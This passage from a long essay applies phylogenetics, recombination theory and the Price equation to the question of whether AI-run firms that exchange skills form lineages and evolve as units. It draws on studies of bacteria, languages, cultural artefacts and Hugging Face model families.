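Simulations are more encouraging. In *Bacterial Phylogenetic Reconstruction from Whole Genomes Is Robust to Recombination*, Hedge and Wilson (2014) simulated 1,000 populations of 100 genomes each, so they knew the true tree of cell divisions. Standard methods recovered more than 97% of its branches despite transfer, and still recovered 93% when they raised the transfer rate to eight times their original maximum.

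The branch lengths, which should show how much time has passed, were badly wrong. The simulated populations appeared to grow faster than they did, and some appeared to grow when their size was constant. Removing the positions that showed signs of transfer made this worse, because old transfers are easier to detect than recent ones, so the correction removed too much from the oldest branches. The programs also overstated the certainty of each branch. A tree of firms might similarly show correctly which firm came from which but give the wrong dates for when they separated.

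The amount of DNA left untouched by transfer may explain much of the disagreement. Hedge and Wilson reasoned that transfer would have to affect the whole genome continually to hide the true tree, and Sakoparnig and colleagues found that this is roughly what has happened in *E. coli*. Transfer among real strains is also not random. Some pairs of strains had just one variant that only they shared, while another pair had 2,965. Averaging over many genes cancels out the effects of random transfer, but not this kind of bias.

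A related dispute concerns the tree of all life. Biologists usually build it from a few dozen genes that nearly every cell has, most of them involved in making proteins. Critics nicknamed the result the "tree of 1%", after the small share of genes used to build it (Koonin 2015, *The Turbulent Network Dynamics of Microbial Evolution*). W. Ford Doolittle and colleagues objected to the whole approach, partly because anyone can draw a tree of similarities between things with no common descent, such as kitchen utensils.

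Koonin replies that the tree of these few genes also predicts the history of others. When Koonin and colleagues compared it with thousands of single-gene trees, it accounted for almost 40% of the variation in their shapes, and most of the rest looked like random exchange. Koonin calls it a "statistical tree of life", meaning the strongest trend among many gene histories. This answers the complaint about the 1%, but the tree is still a poor guide to any one gene's history. Doolittle's warning also fits the *E. coli* result, where the data produced a clear tree that doesn't show descent.

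### Why distance can keep groups apart

A bacterium can replace a stretch of its chromosome with foreign DNA only if the two closely match, because the cell has to line them up and its repair enzymes often block poor matches. Successful swaps therefore become much rarer as two groups of bacteria diverge. Koonin notes that the swaps stop once the groups have diverged far enough, and that each gene then has its own tree-like history, though the trees may differ between genes.

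This can keep groups distinct although both continue to take in DNA. Let d be the percentage of letters that differ between two groups. In each period, mutation adds m percentage points of difference, and exchange removes a share r₀ of the existing difference if the groups are almost identical. Suppose exchange becomes ten times rarer with every five points of divergence. Then

change in d = m − r₀ × 10^(−d/5) × d

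If m is 0.2 and r₀ is 0.5, mutation adds 0.2 points to the difference between two groups. When the groups differ by 2%, exchange removes about 0.4 points, so they grow more alike. When they differ by 10%, exchange removes only 0.05 points, so they drift further apart. The threshold is about 5.8%, and two groups that some accident keeps apart long enough to pass it can stay distinct after contact resumes.

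The barrier does not stop plasmids, which need no match.

AI models have a similar barrier. Developers often fine-tune a published model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose, and they can merge two fine-tuned models by combining their weights. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that merging is feasible only for models that come from the same base model. Its experiments used 27 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Merging can therefore join branches within one base model's family, but it cannot join two families. Distillation still can, because it trains one model on another's answers and needs nothing else from it.

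Whether two lineages can still merge may depend less on how far apart they are than on whether they conflict. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tested when lines of related networks lose the ability to merge. Lines that had only drifted apart could still merge, but lines that had learned conflicting conventions could not. Gilestro did not see this incompatibility develop by itself, so it is unclear how often it would happen in practice.

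Two shops could have such a conflict if "priority 1" means the most urgent order in one and the least urgent in the other. Any skill that mentions priorities would then go wrong after a transfer, even if the shops were otherwise very similar. Agents could make transfer easier by translating a borrowed skill into local terms, which bacteria cannot do with DNA. Common formats such as Agent Plugins would also help. Whether groups of AI-run firms stay distinct may therefore depend more on how easily they can translate skills than on how different they are.

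### Borrowing between languages and crafts

Linguists have the same problem with borrowed words. English borrowed 8% of its basic vocabulary, the common words that languages replace least often, according to *Networks uncover hidden lexical borrowing in Indo-European language evolution* (Nelson-Sathi, List and colleagues, 2010).

Greenhill, Currie and Gray (2009), in *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?*, tested how much borrowing is possible before a family tree can no longer be recovered accurately. They simulated languages evolving along two known trees, with anything from none to half of all traits borrowed every 1,000 years, then tried to recover the trees from the simulated languages. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021) reports that the recovered trees were very close to the true ones up to a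 rate of about 15% per 1,000 years. English would be below that rate even if it had borrowed all of its 8% within one millennium.

The estimated separation dates were less reliable and tended to be too recent, because borrowed words make two languages more alike, just as a later split would. Borrowing also reduced accuracy more when it was concentrated among a few languages, and on lopsided trees with short branches. AI-run firms could well have both problems, with thousands of them borrowing from a few popular sources and new firms splitting off every week.

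The 15% limit does not carry over directly to firms because it depends on how fast languages change. Comparing borrowing with a firm's own changes is more useful. If a firm rewrites about as many instructions in three months as a language replaces basic words in 1,000 years, the equivalent limit would be about 15% of a firm's traits borrowed per quarter. A firm that imports one large bundle of skills could exceed that limit in a day.

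Other simulations were less encouraging. Evans and colleagues describe those by Charles Nunn and others, who concluded that researchers should trace traits along a tree only when they are almost certain that the traits passed from parent to offspring. Thomas Currie and others replied that borrowing in these simulations was unrealistically frequent. That may be true for human cultures, but firms that can copy a file in seconds might borrow that often. Borrowing can distort even a family tree of sports. Canadian football descends from rugby union, but a tree of football codes placed it closer to American football, its neighbour.

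Simulations can't show how much cultures borrow in practice. Collard, Shennan and Tehrani (2006), in *Branching, blending, and the evolution of cultural similarities and differences*, approached that question by fitting trees to 21 sets of cultural data and 21 sets of biological data. If cultures mostly blend through trade and contact, the cultural data should fit a tree much worse than species do. They used the retention index, which compares the number of changes a tree requires with the best and worst cases:

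retention index = (most changes possible − changes on this tree) / (most changes possible − fewest changes possible)

Suppose four of eight shops have the same rule. A tree that puts those four on one branch needs only one change to explain the rule, while the worst tree needs four. If the tree that best fits all the shops' traits needs two, the index for this rule is (4 − 2) / (4 − 1), or about 0.67. A value of 1 means the trait fits the tree perfectly.

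*The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood* gives the average as 0.59 for culture and 0.61 for biology, a difference that was not statistically significant. Collard and colleagues concluded that blending has not always been more important than branching, and that researchers should check each case. Neither kind of data fits a tree especially well, so the result does not show that cultures borrow little. Morrison, in *Are phylogenetic patterns the same in anthropology and biology?*, repeated the comparison but treated DNA and visible features separately. Cultural data fitted trees about as well as DNA did, but worse than visible features. Morrison argues that a network, which can show both branching and borrowing, would suit cultural data better.

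Some crafts have histories that fit a family tree much better than others. *Phylomemetics* describes Ilya Tëmkin and Niles Eldredge's study of two musical instruments. Designs of the Baltic psaltery, a plucked folk instrument, mostly fitted a tree. Competing manufacturers of the cornet, a brass instrument, borrowed so heavily from each other's designs that the cornet's history looked more like a web. AI-run firms are more like the cornet makers, since they compete for customers and can see one another's products.

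### Family trees of AI models

No AI artefact has better family records than the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to use and adapt. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million of them. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over several generations, though only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring themselves.

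*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models at least two steps down a family tree from an original received only 7% of downloads. Many firms seem to copy a popular model once, rather than build long chains of models descended from it.

Laufer and colleagues treated the text describing each model, such as its licence, languages and tasks, as a kind of DNA. Models in the same family had more similar descriptions than random pairs. But on average, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If each offspring changed a random 10% of its traits, it would differ from its parent in 10% of them and from its sibling in nearly 20%.

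The offspring must therefore be changing in the same direction. Many drop languages other than English, and their documentation is on average about half as long as their parent's. The documentation of about 30% of derived models contains the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that much of the resemblance comes from the tools developers use. The same could happen with firms. If fifty shops start from one template and all adapt it to the same payment company, they will share changes that the template lacks. A program building the family tree might then insert an ancestor that never existed between the template and the shops.

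These findings concern descriptions of models, not their weights or behaviour, and developers supplied the information about parents. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody verifies such reports, and presents a method for inferring parents without seeing any weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the answers it trained on, and models later fine-tuned from it tend to keep part of that increase. A model that has learned tasks 1 and 2 is therefore a likely offspring of one that has learned only task 1, and the extra task shows which of the two came later.

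Across 25 small trees, the method found the right parent for 74% of models when the researchers tested it with the original training examples. Guessing would have been right for 12.5% to 17%. But the method needs a complete set of models and a list of every task used in training, and it assumes each model has one parent.

Merged models have several parents, so Laufer and colleagues left them out of their similarity analysis. They also found that merging was much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. Biologists represent mixed ancestry with a phylogenetic network, which *Adapting cluster graphs for inference of continuous trait evolution on phylogenetic networks* (2025) defines as a diagram of descent in which a member can have more than one parent but can't be its own ancestor. Networks are harder to infer than trees. *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (2026) notes that common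 statistical methods generally can't identify the root, the point where the history begins, so many connections have no direction. Reliable dates on firms' files would settle the direction of many of them.

A model with two parents can stay within one line of descent if one parent is the other's ancestor. In a population that Gilestro followed for six generations, merging a model with its own ancestor gave better results in every run than merging it with a contemporary. A firm that restores part of last year's configuration does much the same thing, which creates a loop in its history but brings in nothing from another family.

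### How to measure descent among AI-run firms

Measuring transfer among firms would begin by dividing each configuration into components, such as the organization chart, the pricing instructions, the refund skill and the tool connections. Investigators would then compare dated versions of each component and classify every change:

| Evidence | Record as |
|---|---|
| The parent had the text when the firm began as its copy | Inherited |
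| A log shows a member of the firm writing it, and no older match exists elsewhere | Self-made |
| An import log or a distinctive match points to an older, unrelated source | Imported |
| None of these | Unknown |

Researchers should flag changes that come from a live dependency or a new version of the underlying model, since the firm did not choose them. Leaving out changes of unknown origin would bias the results, because a heavily edited import is harder to recognize than an exact copy.

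Counting imports alone would understate their effect, because one import can change hundreds of lines. Didelot and Wilson (2015), in *ClonalFrameML*, use a ratio that allows for this in bacteria. For firms it would be

imported changes / self-made changes = i × l × v

where i is the number of imports per self-made change, l is the number of lines in an average import, and v is the share of those lines that differ from what the firm had before. With one import for every 20 self-made changes, 200 lines per import and 30% of the lines new, the ratio is 0.05 × 200 × 0.3 = 3. Imports would then be rare events that nonetheless bring in three times as many changes as the firm makes itself.

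Where logs are missing, investigators could adapt Didelot and Wilson's method for finding imports. It compares each genome with its reconstructed ancestor and looks for stretches with unusually many differences, which suggest that a whole piece arrived at once. In a simulation with 248 imports, it found 213, with no false positives. The imports it missed were mostly short and introduced few differences. The method also underestimates transfer when later imports overwrite earlier ones, as would happen if a firm replaced its refund skill three times between two backups.

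The next step is to build a separate tree for each component. *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* similarly built separate networks for different parts of human culture, and found signs of more mixing in religion than in social organization or subsistence.

Groups of four firms make the trees easy to compare, because four firms can pair up in only three ways. Suppose shops A and B are copies of one firm, and C and D are copies of another. If firms only inherit and edit, every component should pair A with B and C with D. Suppose twelve components give this result:

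| Pairing | Components |
|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 7 |
| A with C, B with D | 4 |
| A with D, B with C | 1 |

Seven components agree with the founding records, compared with about four if the pairings were random. The five that disagree may not all be transfers. Evans and colleagues point out that about 30% of the human genome gives a different tree from the accepted one for humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, because the apes' common ancestors already carried several variants, which their descendants inherited unevenly. A parent firm that ran two refund skills side by side could produce the same kind of mismatch. Uneven inheritance should favour the two wrong pairings about equally, so a large excess of one suggests transfer, or at least similar circumstances. Four against one is too small a sample to tell, since five coin tosses split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time, but forty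 against ten would be strong evidence.

The pattern of agreement would show what kind of family history firms have. Evans and colleagues set out four possibilities for cultures, which they take from work by Robert Boyd and others:

- If nearly all components give the same tree, firms resemble animal species, and one family tree describes them well.
- If a core agrees while other parts move freely, a tree of the core is useful. The organization chart and main instructions might form such a core, with skills coming and going around it.
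- If components travel in sets, such as a refund skill with its fraud check, each set has a tree but the firm as a whole does not.
- If hardly any components agree, firms are temporary collections of parts. Selection might still act on the parts, but a family tree of firms would explain very little.

Frequent exchange within a group of firms can produce a tree that looks like descent, so even a strong core tree needs another check. Investigators could repeat the *E. coli* test by removing all the traits that fit the tree and rebuilding it from the rest. If they get the same tree, it probably reflects which firms exchange parts. Founding records would be a more direct check, if they show which configuration each firm copied and not just who owned the firm.

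No public dataset appears to contain what this procedure needs. Investigators would mainly need a series of dated, complete configurations from each firm, starting on its first day and saved often enough to catch successive imports. They would also need import logs that include the merge rule the owner chose, the version of the underlying model, and the source records that formats such as the Agent Companies specification allow. The sample should include failed firms, because a missing ancestor can make two of its offspring look unrelated, and firms on several platforms, because those on one platform share its defaults. Investigators should know the true history of at least some firms in advance, to measure how often the method is wrong. Seddik's reconstruction of how skills spread on GitHub, for example, was usually wrong about the source.

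Many owners would refuse to hand over their firms' instructions and memories. They could instead provide a hash of each paragraph, which would identify exact copies without revealing the text. But the hashes would miss edited copies and make firms look more independent than they are.

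## Whether selection acts on whole firms or on their parts

Suppose a shop goes bankrupt after a thousand other shops have copied its refund skill. Selection has removed the shop, but the skill is still common. If this happened often, competition would produce better skills without producing better firms. Whether competition also improves firms depends largely on how long a successful combination of parts stays together. Population geneticists have studied that question in organisms that exchange genes, using mathematics, simulations and bacterial genomes. Nobody seems to have tested their results on AI-run firms.

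### The Price equation

George Price, who had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory, published an equation in 1970 that divides any change in a population's average into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a parent's value for some trait, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from parents to offspring. A parent's fitness, w, is its share of the offspring divided by its share of the parents, so the average fitness is 1. Δz is the change in the trait from a parent to its own offspring.

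In Price's equation, the first term on the right is selection, defined as the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness. It covers every change during transmission.

Suppose 50 of 100 shops have a fraud skill (z = 1) and 50 don't (z = 0). Over a year, shops with the skill leave 1.2 successors each on average, and shops without it leave 0.8. A shop that simply survives counts as its own successor. Selection therefore raises the number with the skill from 50 to 60. But half of the 40 successors of the other shops import the skill, which adds 20, and a tenth of the 60 lose it when another import overwrites it, which subtracts 6. The year ends with 74 shops out of 100 that have the skill:

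0.24 = 0.10 + 0.14

Selection accounts for 10 of the 24 percentage points and transfer for the other 14.

*The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* describes two ways that transfer can affect the second term of the Price equation. Imports that are random with respect to the trait make offspring less like their parents, which slows the response to selection but doesn't change its direction. Biased imports, such as those that result when shops copy whatever is most common or most successful, can change the trait's average even if every shop leaves the same number of successors. In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, random imports lower h², but the equation has no term for biased ones.

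Price's equation is true by definition and predicts nothing. Matthijs van Veelen and others have compared it to a footballer's statement that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but points out that a child learning football needs to be told this. When the equation is applied to firms, anyone who says that selection improved them has to specify what counts as a parent, which is hard when a firm has taken its parts from many places.

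### Firms with several sources

In the usual form of the equation, each offspring has one parent. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, allow any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants. For firms, one would draw a link from each source to each firm that took the trait from it. The equation then has three terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(a, z) + average of (z′ − z) over all links − Cov(b, z′)

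Here a is the number of links leaving an old firm divided by the average for old firms, b is the number of links reaching a new firm divided by the average for new firms, and z′ is the new firm's trait.

Suppose old shop A refunds up to $30 without approval and old shop B up to $90, an average of $60. New shop C copies A's limit, while new shop D looks at both and chooses $60. The new shops average $45, which is $15 less than the old ones. A is linked to two new shops and B to only one, and this difference in influence contributes −$10. Along the three links, the limit changes by $0, +$30 and −$30, which average zero. The remaining −$5 comes from the third term, which corrects for the fact that an average over links counts D twice because it has two sources.

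Some new firms take a trait from outside the population altogether. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) deals with these separately. If a fraction p of the new firms have no source among the old ones, the total change is

Δz̄ = (1 − p) × (change among linked firms) + p × (average of unlinked firms − old average)

If a fifth of new shops take a $100 limit from a public template and the old average was $60, the template alone raises the average by $8. A firm can also be only partly linked to earlier firms. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) gives the example of a child with one recorded parent and one missing from the records. Similarly, a new shop might copy a known firm but take its refund skill from a repository that has since been deleted.

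Links can also differ in strength. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, gives each link a weight and lets the same individual be both a source and a recipient. This would suit two shops that copy from each other, or a shop that took 200 lines from one firm and two from another. Borgstede acknowledges that one individual's influence on another is often hard to measure in practice.

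Once links replace parentage, a firm's fitness can differ from trait to trait. The bankrupt shop had a thousand successors for its refund skill and perhaps none for its prices. An investigator who treats firms as the things that reproduce would count the spread of the refund skill as transmission, while one who treats refund skills as the things that reproduce could count the same thousand copies as selection. Both descriptions are consistent with the equation, so it can't settle which better explains how firms adapt.

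It can, however, expose improvements that involve no selection at all. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. In three versions of the simulation, songs became simpler and so easier to learn, and their average complexity fell in almost the same way. Selection caused the change only in the first version, where learners preferred singers with simple songs. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot the more surprising notes. In the third, learners preferred complicated songs but forgot so much that they still ended up singing simpler ones.

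AI agents also change texts in consistent directions when they retell them. If refund instructions become shorter and tidier as they pass between firms, the change is not evidence that firms with tidy instructions do better.

### When successful combinations stay together

Selection can act on a firm's whole configuration only if the configuration lasts long enough to succeed or fail as a unit. In *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition*, Neher and Shraiman (2009) studied the equivalent problem for genes. They simulated populations of 500 to a million organisms, each with 25 to 200 genes that come in two versions.

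In the model, each gene adds a small amount to an organism's fitness regardless of the other genes, and the complete combination of genes adds a bonus or a penalty. In the simpler of the model's two versions, this bonus or penalty is a random number for each combination, so changing a single gene replaces it with a new random number.

The model starts with a diverse population. In every generation, fitter organisms leave more offspring. With probability r, recombination gives an offspring each gene at random from either of two parents. Otherwise the offspring is an exact copy of one parent.

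If r is low, an organism with an unusually good combination of gene versions leaves exact copies faster than recombination breaks the combination up. The population soon consists of a few large groups of identical organisms that compete with one another. A version of a gene spreads if it belongs to a winning combination, even if it would do harm in most others.

If r is high, recombination breaks up every combination of genes, even the best, within a few generations. Each version of a gene appears in many combinations, and it spreads if its average effect across them is good. In two simulated populations of 500, with equally strong interactions between genes, large groups of identical organisms formed when r was 0.1 but not when it was 0.4.

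The switch between the two regimes is abrupt when many genes are involved. Recombination removes a share r of a combination's copies in each generation, so the combination can grow as a unit only if

its bonus − the average bonus > r

Some combinations meet this condition and take over, but only when r is below a critical value. That value is proportional to the strength of the interactions, measured by how widely the bonuses vary. It also rises slowly with population size, because a larger population tries more combinations and finds better ones.

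Evolution is faster below the critical rate because combinations differ much more in fitness than single genes do. In *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits*, Neher and Shraiman (2011) estimate that the frequencies of gene versions change faster by a factor of about the square root of the number of genes, or about ten times faster with 100 genes. Large populations in the 2009 simulations became fittest when the rate was just below critical. At that rate, recombination still produced new combinations, but the best ones could last. Just above the critical rate, the final fitness was sharply lower because selection no longer acted on the bonuses.

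If transfer among firms were high, selection would favour skills that work reasonably well in almost any firm. A refund skill that is excellent with one fraud check but poor without it would do badly, because most firms that imported it would not have that check.

### How much transfer a combination can survive

A simplified calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose a rare combination of traits lets its firms multiply by 1 + s in each round of selection, while the average firm just replaces itself. In each round, transfer breaks the combination in a share r of those firms. The combination spreads only if

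(1 + s)(1 − r) > 1

With s = 0.2, r has to stay below 0.2/1.2, or about 17%, for the combination to spread. If 100 firms start with the combination and r is 10%, about 466 have it after 20 rounds. If r is 25%, only 12 do, although each firm with the combination still has a 20% advantage.

The limit is much lower for each part. If ten parts must all match and firms replace each one independently with probability q, the combination survives a round with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. With s = 0.2, q must be less than about 1.8%.

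| Growth advantage per round | Limit for the whole combination | Limit per part, 10 parts | Limit per part, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 0.49% | 0.049% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 100% | 50% | 6.7% | 0.69% |

The calculation assumes that the combination is so rare that almost any import comes from a firm without it. It also assumes that every import replaces one of the needed parts with something different, and that a single wrong part removes the entire advantage. An import that only adds a part, as under Paperclip's rename rule, might do no damage. The calculation further assumes that no firm arrives at the combination again by chance, and that there are enough firms for chance differences to average out. Finally, it keeps the advantage at 20%, although in practice the advantage would shrink as better firms raised the average.

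Real interactions are usually less strict. If losing one of ten parts removed a tenth of the advantage instead of all of it, selection could improve the parts one at a time, and the limit would hardly matter.

The length of a round of selection matters as much as the rate of transfer. If firms take about a year to succeed or fail, and each part has a 1% chance of being replaced each week, a firm will replace about 41% of its parts in that time on average. Only about one in 200 ten-part firms would still have all its original parts. Because agents can import a file in seconds, AI-run firms could easily exchange parts much faster than those exchanges affect whether the firms succeed or fail. If firms also multiplied and failed within weeks, selection would again act more on whole combinations of parts.

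Neher and Shraiman's models differ from firms in two other ways. When two organisms recombine, each parent contributes about half of the offspring's genes, while a firm may import one skill and leave everything else unchanged. The simulations also start with all the variation present and add no mutations, so they show which existing combinations win but not how the parts arose.

### Firms that test what they import

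A firm can try out an import and restore the old version if the new one does harm, whereas genes recombine without anyone checking the result. If the firm catches and reverses a share d of harmful imports, the effective rate falls from q to q(1 − d).

Suppose each of the ten parts in a combination has a 10% chance of being replaced in each round. Without tests, the combination survives a round in 35% of firms, and the number of firms that have it falls by more than half, even with a 20% growth advantage. If tests catch nine out of ten harmful imports, the chance of replacement drops to 1% per part. The combination then survives in 90% of firms, and the number of firms that have it grows by about 8% a round.

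Tests work best when a wrong part does a lot of damage. If the part reduces a shop's sales by a sixth and monthly sales normally vary by about 10%, a before-and-after comparison needs about three months of data on each side. If it reduces sales by 2%, as in the earlier example of a new refund policy, the comparison needs about 200 months. Firms that rely on their own sales figures would therefore protect small, tightly connected sets of parts but could slowly lose larger sets, where each replacement does only slight damage.

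Testing also lets a firm judge a part by its effect within that firm, whereas in Neher and Shraiman's high-recombination regime, selection favours a part for its average effect across many organisms. A firm that tests a refund skill with its own fraud check and customers can keep the skill even if it would be useless to most other firms.

In Price's terms, the benefit of these tests counts as transmission, because firms improve without leaving more successors. Selection on firms may still explain why they test. *The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* argues that when organisms tend to acquire useful traits, selection has probably shaped how they acquire them. If firms that test the skills they import outlast firms that don't, selection on whole firms could spread the habit of testing even as individual skills come and go.

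However, a firm that rejects every imported part that lowers its performance can't leave a local peak, where performance improves only if several parts change at once.

### Parts that travel together

Firms can also avoid breaking a combination by copying all of it. Let t be the number of unrelated firms per round that adopt the entire combination for each firm that already has it. The combination then spreads if

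(1 + s)(1 − r) + t > 1

With s = 0.2 and r = 0.25, the combination shrinks by 10% a round if it spreads only through the growth of its own firms. If every 100 firms that have it also lead 15 others to adopt the whole combination, it grows by 5% a round. The combination then lasts from round to round and may outlive any of the firms that use it.

A package can include only part of what a firm does. In a further simulation, Neher and Shraiman placed three clusters of strongly interacting genes on a chromosome of 100 genes, with weak and scattered interactions elsewhere. Neighbouring genes usually stayed together when chromosomes recombined. As the recombination rate rose, the population went through two transitions instead of one. First, the associations between distant genes disappeared, but the clusters held together and selection acted on each as a block. At a still higher rate, the clusters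 broke up too.

Larger blocks are exposed to more recombination. In their 2011 review, Neher and Shraiman consider genes that each interact with a fixed number of neighbours. The benefit of a good combination then grows with the square root of the number of genes in the block, while the rate at which recombination breaks the block grows in proportion to that number. If, for example, the benefit for firms is 0.1√n for a block of n parts and transfer breaks the block at a rate of 0.02n, the two are equal at 25 parts. Only blocks smaller than that hold together long enough to spread as units.

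A refund skill and its fraud check might form such a block. If each part depended on parts throughout the firm, small blocks would not have this advantage. Neher and Shraiman find that when any two genes are equally likely to interact, the balance between the benefit of a combination and the risk of breaking it up is the same for blocks of every size, so either blocks of all sizes hold together or none do.

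The simulations also suggest that inferring descent from surviving firms alone can be misleading. Recombination was equally likely everywhere along the chromosome, but the surviving organisms had recombined less often inside the clusters, because recombination there usually made organisms less fit. Similarly, if most successful shops have a refund skill and a fraud check from the same source, people may have copied the two together, or shops may have freely mixed skills and checks from different sources and most of those that did so may have closed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require records of the shops that failed.

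### Genes that spread without their genomes

If bacteria never exchanged DNA, a useful mutation could spread only along with the rest of the genome in which it arose. The descendants of one cell would replace all the others, and the population would lose most of its diversity. Biologists call this a genome-wide sweep. In a gene-specific sweep, the useful gene moves into other genomes as it spreads, so the population gains the gene and keeps its diversity in the rest of the genome.

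Jesse Shapiro and colleagues found signs of gene-specific sweeps in ocean bacteria. In *Population Genomics of Early Events in the Ecological Differentiation of Bacteria* (2012), they compared 20 genomes of closely related *Vibrio* from two habitats that differ in the size of the particles the bacteria live on. A few regions of the genome clearly separated the two groups. In most of the rest, the bacteria did not group by habitat, which is hard to explain if one whole genome had taken over each habitat.

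The most recent exchanges of DNA were mostly between bacteria from the same habitat, so the two groups seem to have been gradually separating. A few useful genes apparently spread through each habitat before the bacteria began to form distinct groups. Firms might follow the same order. A skill for handling perishable goods could spread through food shops with otherwise unrelated configurations, and those shops might then increasingly exchange skills with each other rather than with other firms.

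The cause of gene-specific sweeps is less certain. Nobuto Takeuchi and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that estimated recombination rates in bacteria look far too low for a useful gene to spread to other genomes before its original genome takes over. In their model, viruses attack whichever strain is most common, which keeps any one strain from replacing the rest and gives a useful gene time to pass between them. Firms could face something similar if rivals or fraudsters learned to exploit the most common configuration.

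### Why some combinations persist despite transfer

*Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia, exchanges DNA often but still consists of recognizable strains. Guillemet and Lehtinen (2026), in *Epistasis mediates the role of negative frequency-dependent selection in bacterial strain structure*, propose that competition between the strains helps keep them distinct. The "negative frequency-dependent selection" in the title means that a trait does better when it is rare.

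Their first model has two genes with two versions each, A or a and B or b. A strain can infect someone who already carries another strain, but it does so more easily if the two differ, because they then compete less for the same nutrients. Its success relative to infecting an uninfected person is k₀ if the strains differ in both genes, k₁ if they differ in one and k₂ if they are the same. The effect on combinations then depends on the product

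(AB + ab − Ab − aB) × (k₀ − 2k₁ + k₂)

The first bracket compares how many people carry each kind of strain. The second is positive if differing in both genes helps more than twice as much as differing in one. Suppose k₀ is 1, k₁ is 0.3 and k₂ is 0.1. Then the second bracket is 0.5, and whichever pair starts out more common, AB and ab or Ab and aB, becomes more common still through selection. If k₁ is 0.8 instead, the second bracket is −0.5, and selection makes the more common pair less common.

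The starting conditions decide which pairing wins, and neither is better in itself. Recombination works against both, so strains last in the model only where this effect is strong enough to outweigh recombination. In a second model, some versions of a gene help bacteria reach uninfected people and others help them compete for people already infected. There, one pairing can also have a permanent advantage.

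Shops could behave in the same way. Suppose a shop can offer a wide or narrow range of goods and either fast or cheap delivery, and that it escapes competition only by differing from its rivals in both. One city might end up with wide-range shops that deliver fast and narrow-range shops that deliver cheaply, while another ends up with the opposite pairing. Someone who saw only the first city might conclude that a wide range needs fast delivery.

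Guillemet and Lehtinen tested for such reversals in more than 3,000 pneumococcal genomes from Thailand, Massachusetts and Southampton. They examined 900 genes that only some of the bacteria have, looking for pairs that usually occur together in one place and usually apart in another. They excluded pairs that lie close together on the chromosome. To account for shared ancestry, they compared the results with simulated genes that evolved independently of one another along the bacteria's family trees.

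Reversals between Thailand and each of the other two places were more than twice as common as in the simulations. There was no clear excess between Massachusetts and Southampton, perhaps because their bacteria mix more. A fixed advantage would keep the same distant pairs together everywhere, but the researchers found no consistent sign of this. The reversals fit the model, but Guillemet and Lehtinen say they cannot tell how much of the pattern the proposed mechanism causes. The models also cover only two genes at a time.

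The study suggests a way to investigate firms by comparing markets that rarely exchange files. If the same two skills occur together in several of these markets, they probably work well together. If they occur together in one market but apart in another, history and competition are more likely explanations.

### Woese's threshold

Carl Woese, the microbiologist who identified the archaea as a separate branch of life, thought that early evolution had no lasting lineages of organisms. In *On the Evolution of Cells* (2002), he proposed that the first cells were so simple and loosely organized that they could replace almost any of their parts with parts from other cells. He thought useful inventions spread through the whole community of cells, which evolved as a unit.

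As cells became more complex, their parts came to depend on one another, so foreign parts fitted less well. Eventually cells changed more through inheritance than through borrowing. Woese called this point the Darwinian threshold, because the stable lines of descent that Darwin's theory describes exist only beyond it.

This is a conjecture about events more than three billion years ago, and the evidence for it is indirect. But it is compatible with Neher and Shraiman's model, in which stronger interactions raise the critical rate of recombination. If cells kept exchanging genes at the same rate while their genes became more interdependent, the critical rate could eventually rise above the actual one, and whole combinations of genes would begin to spread as units. Woese adds that interdependence also makes successful transfers rarer, so cells would reach that point sooner.

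AI-run firms could become more or less tightly integrated over time. The owner of a young firm assembled from public skills can replace almost any part of it. After two years, the firm's instructions may refer to one another, its agents' notes may assume particular suppliers, and an outside skill may no longer fit. Common formats and agents that translate borrowed skills make parts easier to replace. Unlike cells, firms can also pay to have their parts separated again.

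### What improves when everything is shared

Kalin Vetsigian, Carl Woese and Nigel Goldenfeld argued in *Collective Evolution and the Genetic Code* (2006) that a community could build something complex before stable lineages existed. Their example is the genetic code, the rules by which cells translate each three-letter word of DNA into a building block of a protein or a signal to stop. Nearly all organisms use the same code, and it limits the damage from mistakes because similar words tend to stand for similar building blocks.

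Ordinary descent does not easily explain why the genetic code is both good and universal. Once a cell has many genes written in one code, almost any change to it garbles many proteins. Separate lineages should therefore get stuck with different codes, most of them mediocre.

Vetsigian and colleagues simulated organisms that each had a code and a set of genes. The genes adapted to the code, and the code could change if that helped the organism read its genes. Without gene transfer, the organisms got stuck with different codes. When they exchanged genes, an organism with an unusual code misread what it borrowed, so it benefited from moving closer to its neighbours' codes. The codes converged on a common one that was also better at limiting the effects of errors.

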